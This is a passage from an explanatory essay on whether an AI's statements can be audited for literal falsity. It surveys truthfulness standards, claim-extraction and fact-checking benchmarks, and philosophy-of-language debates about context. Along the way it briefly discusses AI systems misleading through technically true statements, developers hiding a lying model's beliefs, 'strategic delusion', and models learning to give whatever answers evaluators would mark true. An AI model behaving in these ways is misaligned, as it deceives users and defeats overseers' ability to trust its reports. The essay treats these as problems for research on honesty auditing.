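# How easy is it to tell whether an AI's statement is literally false?

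## What is a literal-truth audit, and why is falsity thought to be easy to check?

A literal-truth audit checks an AI system's output, claim by claim, for false statements. The auditor may be a person, a panel or another AI system, and does not consider the system's aims or the impression the reader took away. Some proposals for honest AI rely on these audits because their proponents think an outsider can determine whether a statement is false but cannot easily determine what a machine believes or intends.

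Philosophers of language distinguish a sentence, which is a string of words, from a proposition, which is what somebody says by using the sentence on a particular occasion. If one person says "It is raining" in Leeds on Monday and another says it in Lisbon on Friday, they use the same sentence but express different propositions, and one may be true while the other is false. Truth and falsity, the two truth values, belong to propositions. An auditor doesn't need a deep theory of truth. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a long proposal for standards of AI speech, uses the common-sense view that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

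People also communicate things without stating them. Suppose a man selling his car tells a buyer, "It has never broken down on me," but he bought the car only nine days ago. His statement is true, but he also suggests that he has driven the car long enough for its record to be meaningful, which is false. Philosophers call this kind of suggestion an implicature. The listener infers it from the speaker's decision to say those words, though the words do not state it. A statement is literally false when the proposition it expresses is false, whatever else it suggests, so the seller has said nothing literally false.

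### Two standards

A literal-truth standard is a rule that an AI must not state falsehoods. It does not cover true statements that mislead, so a chatbot that sold cars the way the seller did would comply with it. A non-deception standard is a rule that an AI must not try to create false beliefs, whether by false statements or true ones. The chatbot would break this rule if it was trying to make the buyer draw the wrong conclusion. An auditor would have to establish that intent, and the transcript alone may not be enough.

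Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has adopted a non-deception standard. Its text on Claude's character, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), asks that Claude never try to create false impressions in a user's mind, including through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implicature. Anthropic also asks Claude to be "truthful", by which it means that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Evans and colleagues call this being honest. In their definitions, a system is *honest* if, for every statement S, it states S only if it believes S. It is *truthful* if it states S only if S is true, and *undeluded* if it believes S only if S is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with mistaken beliefs will state falsehoods in good faith. A system that never states anything is trivially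 truthful and honest, so developers also have to aim for one that answers questions.

Evans and colleagues would also like AI systems to meet the more demanding ideal of being "broadly truthful", which means avoiding lies, not using true statements to mislead, being clear and cooperative in conversation, and being open about the limits of their knowledge. But they think this ideal is too vague to enforce. Developers could not tell what it required of them, outsiders would struggle to recognise a breach, and nobody could set up a fair and transparent body to judge one. They also reject a rule against *damaging* falsehoods, because somebody would have to trace the effects of each statement, which takes a lot of work and would miss people who never found out that a machine had deceived them. A rule against stating falsehoods avoids both problems. Enforcing it doesn't require knowing why the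 system made the statement or how any listener reacted, and it almost never forces the system to disclose anything, since the system can always stay silent.

The obvious objection is that such a rule does not penalize the car seller. Evans and colleagues reply that the buyer can ask another question. In what they call "truthfulness amplification", a user who suspects a slanted answer asks the system whether a well-informed third party would judge it misleading, or whether a day's independent research would change the user's mind. A system that must not state falsehoods then has to admit the slant or decline to answer, and declining looks suspicious. This partly answers the objection, but it protects only users who are wary enough to ask. It also means that auditors must still judge whether answers are misleading, because "no, that was not misleading" is a statement that can be false. Evans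 and colleagues recognize this, and suggest that an auditing firm with a public record of past verdicts could give the question a clear answer.

### Why not check honesty instead?

An honesty rule would also ignore effects on listeners, but applying it requires access to the system's beliefs, even if it might seem fairer because it would not punish innocent mistakes. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted a lying system could build one too opaque for anyone to read its beliefs. A large service may also consist of many models that pass material to one another, so it can output a falsehood even though no single model contradicted its own beliefs. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be untrue.

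An honesty rule can also encourage false beliefs. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for making some false statement, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". A rule against falsehoods avoids this problem because the statement stays false whatever the system believes.

An AI's beliefs are still hard to determine, though perhaps not quite as hard as they seemed in 2021. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers can in some cases use mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to get an idea of what the model takes to be true. A test of honesty still depends on knowing this. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026), which treats dishonest output as a kind of software defect, defines an "honesty bug"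 as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own inner judgment at the time it reports. The definition covers only propositions that the output explicitly affirms or denies, so an auditor of honesty, like an auditor of truth, must first work out what the AI asserted. The case for auditing truth rather than honesty leaves open how difficult that step is.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examined whether developers could train an AI system to be honest. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same report, and nobody has measured the sunshine, so they can reward correct answers about rainfall but can't check answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour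 is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The system may instead learn to give whatever answers its evaluators would mark as true.

That supports the view that honesty is hard to secure from outside. The same example also shows a limit on checking truth, because neither the developers nor an auditor can tell whether "it was sunny" is true without sunshine data. Checking truth is easier than checking belief only when the auditor has access to the facts. Evans and colleagues accept this, and hold that evaluators need to understand a topic at least as well as the system they are evaluating. Otherwise they must either penalise claims they cannot verify or take them on trust. In 2021 they could add that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. That is no longer true, and auditors will need AI help to establish the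 facts for some claims.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues develop their standard in two steps, arriving at what they call a "negligent suspected-falsehood", which they usually shorten to "negligent falsehood". They do not propose to penalise every false statement.

Evans and colleagues add *suspected* because the people who enforce a standard do not always know what is false, so the rule applies to statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The threshold depends on the setting, and they expect it to change as AI improves. A statement that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true can still break the rule if the system made it with far more confidence than was justified.

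The word *negligent* is included because the system, like the evaluator, does not always know whether a statement is true. It would be unfair to penalise a system for a statement that all the evidence supported at the time. A suspected falsehood is negligent only if an AI system could feasibly have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. To decide this, the evaluator considers what information the system had access to, how well contemporary AI understands the topic, and what standard of evidence the field expects. The benchmark is what AI systems of the time can do, because if it were only what the particular system could do, a company could avoid a finding of negligence by deploying a weak one.

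Suppose an AI that sells hats tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators put the same question to other AI systems built for similar work. If almost all of them would give a markedly more accurate answer, or say that they did not know, the sales system was negligent. If no comparable systems exist, or all of them have the same incentive to exaggerate, evaluators could train benchmark systems to estimate how accurate a statement is. A statement would count as a negligent falsehood if both the evaluators and the benchmark scored it below a set threshold.

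Neither word requires anyone to look into the system's mind or ask why it made the statement, but applying them requires someone to choose where the threshold lies and which other systems make a fair comparison. The standard is therefore less mechanical than Evans and colleagues' short description of verification as "checking if S is true, not checking beliefs". Their argument still depends on that description, because if careful evaluators could not agree on what would make a statement false, they could not judge how likely it was to be false or whether another system had done better.

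No general requirement that AI systems avoid false statements appears to be in force anywhere. For the EU, *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found only "limited, sector-specific truth duties". In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires federal agencies to put "truth-seeking" terms into their contracts for language models, and the Pentagon repeated this requirement to its buyers on 20 October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). These terms work through contracts and vendors' documents and set no test for individual statements. The clause that the General Services Administration, a central federal purchasing agency, brought into effect on 19 October requires only "reasonable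 efforts" towards factual answers, and formal rulemaking is still to come (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### The premise, and three decisions

A strong form of the view that falsity is easy to check is that a competent third party, given the words of an AI's answer and access to the relevant facts, can settle whether each statement in it is false without asking what the system believed or intended, or how any reader understood it. On this view, other careful third parties working separately would reach the same verdict. A question that third parties can settle in this way is adjudicable, so the premise is that literal falsity is adjudicable from words and facts alone.

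The premise that falsity is easy to check does not require the facts to always be easy to find. Nobody knows how common life is in the observable universe, so an auditor may have to leave a confident claim about it unsettled. This is compatible with the premise, because more facts would settle the matter. The premise would be weakened if careful auditors had all the facts and still disagreed, because they interpreted the words differently or disagreed about what would count against the claim. Evans and colleagues hold a more qualified version of the premise. They treat interpreting ambiguous statements as a separate step, and they would let a sufficiently unconfident claim pass.

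Splitting an audit into three decisions helps show where such disagreement could arise. The auditor decides what proposition the AI's words assert, what would make that proposition false, and what the evidence shows. The first two take interpretive judgment, which is deciding what a statement means or what would count against it, as distinct from finding out the facts. If the premise is right, these two decisions are so easy, or careful auditors make them so uniformly, that nearly all the work lies in assessing the evidence.

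Many statements are easy to check for literal truth. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This is false if another city is officially the capital at the time of the answer. Any atlas will confirm that the capital is Canberra, and different auditors would reach the same verdict within seconds. An auditor does have to interpret the statement, taking "capital" in its political sense rather than its financial one and "is" to mean now. But no careful person would read the words otherwise, so the interpretation leaves no room for dispute.

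Suppose the chatbot says that the capital of Bolivia is La Paz. The president and the legislature sit in La Paz, but the constitution names Sucre as the capital. Both facts are in any good encyclopedia. An auditor who takes "capital" to mean the city named in the constitution will mark the statement false, while one who takes it to mean the seat of government will mark it true. Looking up more facts would not settle their disagreement.

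## What has to be decided before any part of an AI answer is marked false?

The claim about Bolivia's capital was a single short sentence, but most AI answers are longer, and many of their sentences make more than one claim. An auditor therefore has to turn the answer into a list of claims before checking it. Researchers who measure the accuracy of language models have a fairly standard routine. They split the answer into short statements, drop the ones nobody could check, and restore any context lost in the splitting. Then they choose a date and a set of sources, label each statement, and combine the labels into a score. Each step requires some interpretive judgment, and a second language model usually makes that judgment at several of the steps.

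To see where these judgments arise, suppose a traveller asks a chatbot about the fictional Veldmere Maritime Museum, and the chatbot replies: "The architect Ida Brandt designed the Veldmere Maritime Museum, which opened in 1931. Admission is free. The museum holds the country's largest collection of model ships, which volunteers put together over forty years. It is well worth an afternoon."

### Splitting the answer

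Claim extraction means splitting an answer into short statements that an auditor can check one at a time, since a sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. Min and colleagues therefore broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model drafted the lists of facts and human annotators revised them.

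It is not obvious how finely to split an answer into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, take the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides into one claim about each state, but an auditor could also extract "California exists". The final score is usually a proportion, so this extra true claim would lower the error rate. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticise an earlier method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), for extracting four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the praise were wrong, one mistake would count twice.

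Other sentences lose part of their meaning when an auditor splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate title solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. An auditor can confirm that he had the title and the reputation without confirming that the title solidified the reputation. The museum answer has a smaller version of this problem, since "volunteers put together over forty years" could be one claim or two.

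Language models now do most of this splitting of answers into claims, and they rarely distort the text. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 passages in which 11 of the splits had defects, and five of those slightly changed the meaning. Correcting the defects moved the average score by only 0.006. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original. These checks test whether the list of claims is faithful to the answer, but two faithful lists for the same answer can still differ in length.

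### Dropping what nobody could check

FActScore and SAFE treat every extracted claim as checkable. In designing FActScore, Min and colleagues knowingly assumed that whether a source supports a fact is "undebatable", and they chose biographies because these are mostly specific and objective. Even so, when they looked closely at 30 claims that annotators had marked unsupported, they found that five were subjective, such as a journalist's tribute to an actor, which the system had copied from Wikipedia.

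The assumption fails more often on other topics. From ordinary online text, SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. VeriScore uses a language model to apply this definition and skip advice, fiction and opinion. Three human raters compared the two methods' lists for which had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 comparisons. Song and colleagues call their definition a working one, and could not say whether the Chuck Norris sentence describes one state or an event and two states.

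The choice of method greatly affects how much of an answer the auditor examines. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several methods on the same 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, which contained 6,490 sentences. SAFE found at least one claim in 98.7 per cent of the sentences, VeriScore in 40.4 per cent, and their own method, Claimify, in 58.3 per cent.

People can make this decision instead, as they did for JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark for automated fact-checkers that Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. They collected two answers from a pool of eleven language models to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A small language model split the 170 answers into claims, and three professional annotators judged each claim. Removing duplicates and 20 claims too garbled to interpret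 left 1,913 claims.

Their guidelines list four kinds of statement that nobody can mark true or false:

- a relative judgment with no stated standard, such as that the government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships
- a conditional about what would happen if some event occurred
- a remark by the AI system about its own position or abilities
- a claim about what people should do or value

The scholarship claim becomes checkable if the answer gives a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen. The annotators labelled 175 claims, or 9.1 per cent, as uncheckable. The percentage depends on a strict rule, because Niwa and colleagues kept the label only when all three annotators chose it. If two annotators thought a claim was pure opinion and the third found a page supporting it, the claim went into the benchmark as supported.

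Any of these definitions except SAFE's would drop "It is well worth an afternoon" from the museum answer.

### Putting the context back

Splitting an answer can leave a claim that makes no sense alone, such as "Admission is free", where a checker cannot know which building is meant. Decontextualisation means rewriting an extracted claim so that someone can understand it without the surrounding text. FActScore left pronouns as they were, SAFE added a separate rewriting step, and VeriScore has the language model read up to three sentences before the passage and one after it. Even so, 13 of the 410 claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* needed the original answer to make sense.

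Adding too much context causes a different error. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of an answer that wrongly describes Quentin Tarantino as an influential director of the 1930s. The small claim "He was a director" is true, but a checker given the rewritten version, "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", would be judging a different claim, which is false. Their method, DnDScore, gives the checker both versions and has it judge only the short one, using the long one as background. In one of their tests, the rewritten claim that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career included the wrong real name for him. FActScore rejected that claim, while DnDScore accepted the short version.

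Wanner and colleagues applied different combinations of splitting, rewriting and checking to the same set of biographies by 12 language models. The average share of supported claims ranged from 33.0 to 61.5 per cent. Adding background to the same small claims changed about 17 per cent of the verdicts, nearly all from false to true. Part of the spread probably reflects their checker, a 7-billion-parameter model that was small even in 2024 and that a missing name could easily confuse. Repetition also contributed to the highest score, because when the software added context before splitting, it produced the same easy fact several times, for instance that Dr. Dre was a rapper.

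Before any fact-checking, Claimify uses a language model to discard sentences it judges too ambiguous to check. The model first removes unverifiable material from a sentence, then looks for words or grammar that allow more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may mean that AI advanced both fields at each company or only one field at each. The model then predicts whether a group of readers, given the question and the surrounding text, would probably agree on one reading. If it predicts that they would not, it discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear.

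Few sentences are discarded for ambiguity alone. Metropolitansky and Larson set aside 590 of 6,490 sentences, about 9 per cent, as either ambiguous or malformed (fragments, questions and bare references). They classed 8 per cent of sentences as malformed, which leaves roughly 1 per cent set aside only for ambiguity. The sentences came mostly from ordinary web-search answers, so more might be ambiguous in contentious or carelessly written text.

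The original text supported 99.0 per cent of the claims Claimify extracted from the remaining sentences, level with VeriScore and ahead of SAFE at 96.6 per cent. Claimify also agreed with human annotators 91.8 per cent of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual claim, the best of six methods. That comparison leaves out the sentences Claimify had declined to interpret, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

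Metropolitansky and Larson also tested whether each claim carried enough context. They had a language model write the fullest version of the claim that the answer allowed, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for between 11.5 and 13.5 per cent of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine, with Claimify at the low end. Some of the reversals came from the search returning different pages, but a checker's verdict can also depend on how much of the surrounding text the claim includes. *TriQua* (2026) describes one attempt at a better compromise, which stores each claim as a simple core with its qualifiers attached.

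### Choosing a date and a list of sources

The reference time is the date for which the auditor judges a claim true or false. "Admission is free" may be true in March and false in June. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46 per cent of their questions could change over time, and more than half of those could change within a year. They compared their benchmark with fourteen earlier datasets and found that none recorded a reference time for its labels, so each label holds as of whatever day the annotator searched.

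JSFactCheckBench checks each claim as of the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim gives its own date. In their published examples, that day is 15 February 2026. But some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, so a claim could match everything the model had learned and still count as refuted. This does no harm in a benchmark for testing fact-checkers. An auditor deciding whether an AI system did something wrong might need to use the date of the answer instead. The negligence standard of Evans and colleagues would favor that date, because it excuses a statement that all the evidence supported at the time.

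The auditor also has to decide which sources count. Min and colleagues ask whether a source that users trust, in their case Wikipedia, *supports* a claim, and they avoid the word "true". Their method assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself, but Wikipedia occasionally does. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and found that Wikipedia had no page for 43 per cent of the subjects. For those subjects, they used 133 websites that they had chosen in advance. SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search, so the evidence in effect depends on Google's ranking.

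Niwa and colleagues settled on a list of 1,397 internet domains before searching. It includes government bodies, universities, companies, established news organisations, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. They excluded blogs, whose authors are often anonymous, and two fact-checking sites, which might already have published a verdict on the claim. They also left out PDF files because long documents would take annotators too much time. Annotators had up to ten pages to read for each claim. Only two claims had no pages, so when annotators could not settle a claim, they almost always had pages that looked relevant but did not answer the question.

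The list includes companies, so a firm's website can count as evidence about the firm. This makes sense for opening hours but less so for boasts. Someone auditing the museum answer would have to decide whether the museum's website can support the claim that its collection is the country's largest.

### Labelling the claims

After fixing the claim, the date and the sources, the auditor can ask whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Auditing methods differ most in how they treat the last case. FActScore labels relevant claims either supported or not supported, so a claim that Wikipedia never mentions gets the same label as one that Wikipedia contradicts. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims and found seven that an annotator could settle only by reading a whole page, often because the page left out something it should have mentioned if true. In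 one, a system had listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, and neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other.

The annotators of JSFactCheckBench sometimes drew the opposite conclusion from missing evidence. They marked a claim that something had *not* happened as supported if none of the pages reported that it had. One such claim was that Japan's weather agency had not announced an early start to extreme heat. Both practices are reasonable, since a film's absence from someone's filmography is some evidence that they didn't work on it, and an announcement that nobody reported was probably never made. But each depends on a judgment about what the source would have included.

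When checkers separate contradicted claims from unsettled ones, the contradicted group can be very small. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55 per cent, contradicted 2.8 per cent and left about 42 per cent inconclusive. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups into an "unsupported" category for all their later work. They acknowledge that an unsupported claim may be one that search snippets cannot settle. One claim labelled unsupported was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era.

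An audit with several checkers also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. In JSFactCheckBench, "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information", because annotators had to quote a passage as evidence for either label. One annotator who found a contradicting page could therefore overrule two who found nothing. If annotators split between "supported" and "refuted", the majority won. These rules settled 98 per cent of the factual labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

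The final labels were 48.6 per cent supported, 13.1 per cent refuted, 29.2 per cent not enough information and 9.1 per cent not truth-evaluable. Each claim took roughly nine minutes of annotators' time and cost about $7.50. Two further annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94 per cent of them. But these two were given each claim with the passage that the original annotators had used. The result therefore shows that people read a given passage in much the same way, but it doesn't test whether they would have extracted the same claim or found the same passage.

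An automated checker may need the full answer to interpret a claim taken from it, but seeing that answer can also bias its verdict. When Niwa and colleagues gave one open model, LLM-jp-4, the whole question and answer along with the evidence, the share of claims it labelled as supported rose from 54 to 93 per cent, although they had instructed it to judge only the target claim. The two commercial models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

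### Turning labels into a score

The same labels can produce very different error rates. The table below applies four ways of counting errors, each similar to a practice described above, to the published counts for JSFactCheckBench.

| What counts as an error | Out of which claims | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | All 1,913 | 13.1% |
| Refuted | The 1,179 marked supported or refuted | 21.2% |
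| Refuted or not enough information | The 1,738 that annotators could evaluate | 46.5% |
| Anything except supported | All 1,913 | 51.4% |

Saeed and Razniewski found that in articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4 per cent of claims were true, 1.2 per cent were false and 30.5 per cent were unverifiable. The model's accuracy is about 98 per cent if the auditor leaves out the unverifiable claims, but only about two-thirds if the auditor counts them as failures.

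Most factuality scores give every claim equal weight, so a wrong answer to the user's question counts no more than an error in a side remark. In JSFactCheckBench, only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, while 65 per cent gave supporting information and 9 per cent were irrelevant. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers, and all six were less accurate on the claims that directly answered the question, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

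A system can also raise its accuracy by saying less. VeriScore corrects for this by requiring a minimum number of supported claims for full marks, but a short, entirely correct answer can lose points as a result. These choices can also affect how models behave. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used VeriScore's verdicts to train a model to judge how confident it should be in each claim.

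### The same answer audited twice

Suppose two auditors, Ana and Ben, check the museum answer in June 2026. The chatbot gave it on 3 March, and the local tourist office still displays it. They find the same facts:

- A newspaper from 1931 reports the opening.
- The national register of historic buildings names a different architect.
- The museum charged nothing in March but introduced a ticket price on 1 May, as the regional press reported.
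- The museum's website describes its collection as the country's largest and credits volunteers with assembling it. No other source covers either point, and no source gives the time they took.

Ana judges the answer as of 3 March, because the chatbot could not have known about a later change. She accepts the museum as a source about itself, and she counts the claims about the volunteers and the forty years separately. She leaves unsettled claims out of the score, as Saeed and Razniewski do when they calculate precision.

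Ben judges whether the answer is true as of June, because visitors are still reading it. He wants an independent source for anything favorable the museum says about itself. He checks "over forty years" as part of the claim about the volunteers, since VeriScore's definition keeps such details with the event. He follows FActScore in counting every unsupported claim as an error. Both auditors leave out the remark about the afternoon.

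| Claim | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | Supported | Supported |
| Ida Brandt designed it | Refuted | Refuted |
| Admission is free | Supported | Refuted |
| It holds the country's largest collection of model ships | Supported | Not settled |
| Volunteers put the collection together | Supported | Not settled, as one claim with the next row |
| They took forty years | Not settled | See previous row |
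| It is well worth an afternoon | Dropped | Dropped |
| **Error rate** | **1 of 5, or 20%** | **4 of 5, or 80%** |

Changing Ana's choices to Ben's one at a time shows how much each affects the error rate. With the June date, two of her five settled claims are false, and the rate rises to 40 per cent. If she also rejects the museum's website as a source, two supported claims become unsettled and are no longer counted, so the rate is two out of three, or 67 per cent. Counting unsettled claims as errors makes it five out of six, or 83 per cent. Treating the volunteers and the forty years as one claim lowers it to Ben's 80 per cent.

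The two auditors are closer on which statements are false. Ana finds one and Ben finds two, and they differ only over the admission price, because they disagree about the date. Ben has no evidence against the claims about the collection, so he would have to let them pass under a literal-truth standard that penalised only proven falsehoods. Evans and colleagues propose also covering suspected falsehoods, which would require Ben to first estimate how likely the claims were to be false.

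## Who decides what an AI asserted?

Ana and Ben could disagree about "Admission is free" because the word "is" doesn't specify a date. Listeners normally take it to mean the moment of speaking, which favours Ana's date. But new people keep reading a displayed answer, and each visitor will take it to be about the day of the visit. Somebody has to choose between these two interpretations before the facts can show whether the statement is true.

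### One sentence, several propositions

Many ordinary words leave this kind of gap. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example "She is happy". It is about Betty if the speaker is pointing at a cat called Betty, and about Annie if the conversation is about a friend called Annie. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, have a babysitter say "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres. Malik is tall for his age but short for a human being, and the sentence doesn't mention a comparison group, so its truth depends on which group the speaker is comparing him with.

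Words such as "everyone" and "all" usually refer to a limited group that the speaker doesn't name. Suppose a conference centre's chatbot sends updates to the night caretaker. At six o'clock it writes that 212 delegates are in the building, and at nine it writes, "Everyone has left." The delegates have gone home, but two cleaners are still working in the kitchen. The second message is true if "everyone" means the delegates and false if it means all the people in the building.

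The philosopher of language Charles Travis devised a case in which a colour word varies in the same way. Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. Admiring the result, she says that the leaves are green, and she seems to speak truly. Then a botanist calls, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia again says that the leaves are green, but this time she seems to speak falsely. The leaves have not changed between the two remarks, and "green" does not have two unrelated meanings, as "bat" does. To judge whether each remark is true, an auditor with a dictionary and a full chemical analysis of the leaves would still need to know what the conversation was about.

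### What a sentence states and what it only suggests

Philosophers disagree about how much of this belongs to the proposition a speaker states. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore defend a minimal view. They accept that context determines what the verb's tense and a short list of words, such as "I", "she", "that" and "now", refer to. Otherwise, they hold, a sentence expresses the same proposition whoever uses it, and listeners gather everything else from the speaker's act of saying it. One of their reasons is that people can report one another's words without knowing the details of the original conversation. For example, a colleague who overheard only the babysitter's sentence could correctly report that she said Malik was quite tall. Cappelen and Lepore also argue that if context can change what "green" contributes to a sentence, there is no principled way to stop it from changing what every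 word contributes.

An auditor who checked minimal propositions would mark "Everyone has left" false, because "everyone" would cover every person there is. Most everyday generalisations would fail in the same way. "Malik is quite tall" would be harder to judge, because the minimal proposition is just that Malik is quite tall, with no comparison class, and it is unclear what measurement would show that to be true. Cappelen and Lepore would not recommend this audit, because they think a speaker asserts many propositions at once and the minimal one is often the least interesting.

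François Recanati and Robyn Carston think that context shapes far more of what a speaker states. Someone who turns down toast at ten in the morning by saying "I've had breakfast" states that she has had breakfast that day. Recanati's test is whether the people in the conversation would recognise a proposition as what she said, and none of them would recognise the claim that she has eaten breakfast at least once in her life. In "If everyone has left, lock the doors", "everyone" means everyone in the building. Carston argues that this restriction must be part of what the sentence states, because it affects when the listener should lock the doors.

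This dispute matters to a literal-truth standard because it determines whether an AI stated a false idea or only suggested it. Suppose a tenant asks a housing company's chatbot whether the lift is safe, and it replies, "An engineer has inspected the lift." The only inspection took place in 2011. On the minimal view, the reply is true and merely suggests something false, so the chatbot has met the standard. Recanati and Carston could say that the reply states that an engineer inspected the lift recently, which is false, so the chatbot has violated the standard. An auditor with the same words and the same inspection record would reach a different verdict depending on the view they took.

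Asking ordinary people what the chatbot said can probably replace only part of the theory. According to *Philosophy of Language in the 21st Century* (2023), competent speakers are good at tracking what somebody asserted, but they have no comparable ability to tell which parts of it come from the meanings of the words and which from the context. Their judgments are therefore useful to an auditor who wants to check what the chatbot asserted in context, but a poor guide for one who wants to check only what is "literally" there.

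A statement may also express no single proposition. In Ray Buchanan's example, a host tells a guest that every beer is in the bucket. The host might mean every beer at the party, every beer he bought for the evening or every beer in the flat. He had no particular one of these propositions in mind, and the guest doesn't need to choose one to get a drink. Buchanan concludes that speakers often mean something more general than a proposition, which any of several propositions would fit. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies reach a related conclusion about "might". If Alex tells Billy that the lost keys might be in the car, Alex could be speaking about what Alex knows or about what the two of them know together. Von Fintel and Gillies think Alex puts both propositions into play. Billy, who has already searched the car, can reject the claim about their joint knowledge even though the claim about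 Alex's knowledge is true.

The auditor therefore has to list the reasonable candidates for what was said and check each one. If they are all true or all false, the vagueness about what was said doesn't matter. If they differ, as with the delegates and the cleaners, the auditor needs a further rule, which doesn't follow from the words or the facts. The chatbot's statement counts as false if one false candidate is enough, but not if every candidate must be false.

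### Whose meaning counts when no person chose the words?

An auditor can often ask a human speaker what they meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they think she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though it was true on the reading obvious to her listeners. They conclude that her intention determines which proposition she expressed.

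They then argue that language models have no such intentions. A model breaks text into numerically labelled units, and "bat" gets the same label whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training rewards the model for predicting the next unit, so if a model intends anything, they suggest, it intends to predict well. A New Yorker giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University recalls facts about the subway and chooses words to express them. In their account, a model has no such facts to recall and picks each unit partly at random. So when a model outputs "Malik is quite tall", they say, there is no fact about whom it meant to compare Malik with. They extend the argument to every word, because they think only a speaker's attitudes can settle which language's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian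 English.

If they are right, an AI's output expresses nothing that could be false, so a literal-truth audit has nothing to check. They do allow that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from the output. They also make an exception, because the user's prompt may supply the comparison class. If a parent asks whether a boy is tall for a five-year-old and the chatbot replies that he is quite tall, the question has already established that he is being compared with other five-year-olds. Many chatbot answers are replies to questions, so more of them may be true or false than the sentences alone suggest.

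Their account of how models work is open to challenge too. Stone and Stojnić describe how a model, after labelling its units of text, computes a new representation for each word from the words around it, so "racket" near "tennis" gets a different representation from "racket" near "din". Researchers have found strong evidence that models distinguish fine shades of word meaning in this way. This doesn't prove that models have intentions, but it weakens the argument that a model cannot distinguish the two meanings of "bat".

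#### Public convention

Stone and Stojnić don't need models to have intentions, because they think intentions don't settle what sentences mean even for people. In one of their examples, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medicine at six o'clock. He points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch has stopped at four when it is actually five. The nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven and can fairly claim to have followed the instruction. The doctor meant something else, but his words, his pointing and the actual time settled what he said. Likewise, a quiz contestant who says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" when she means cats has said something false and loses the point.

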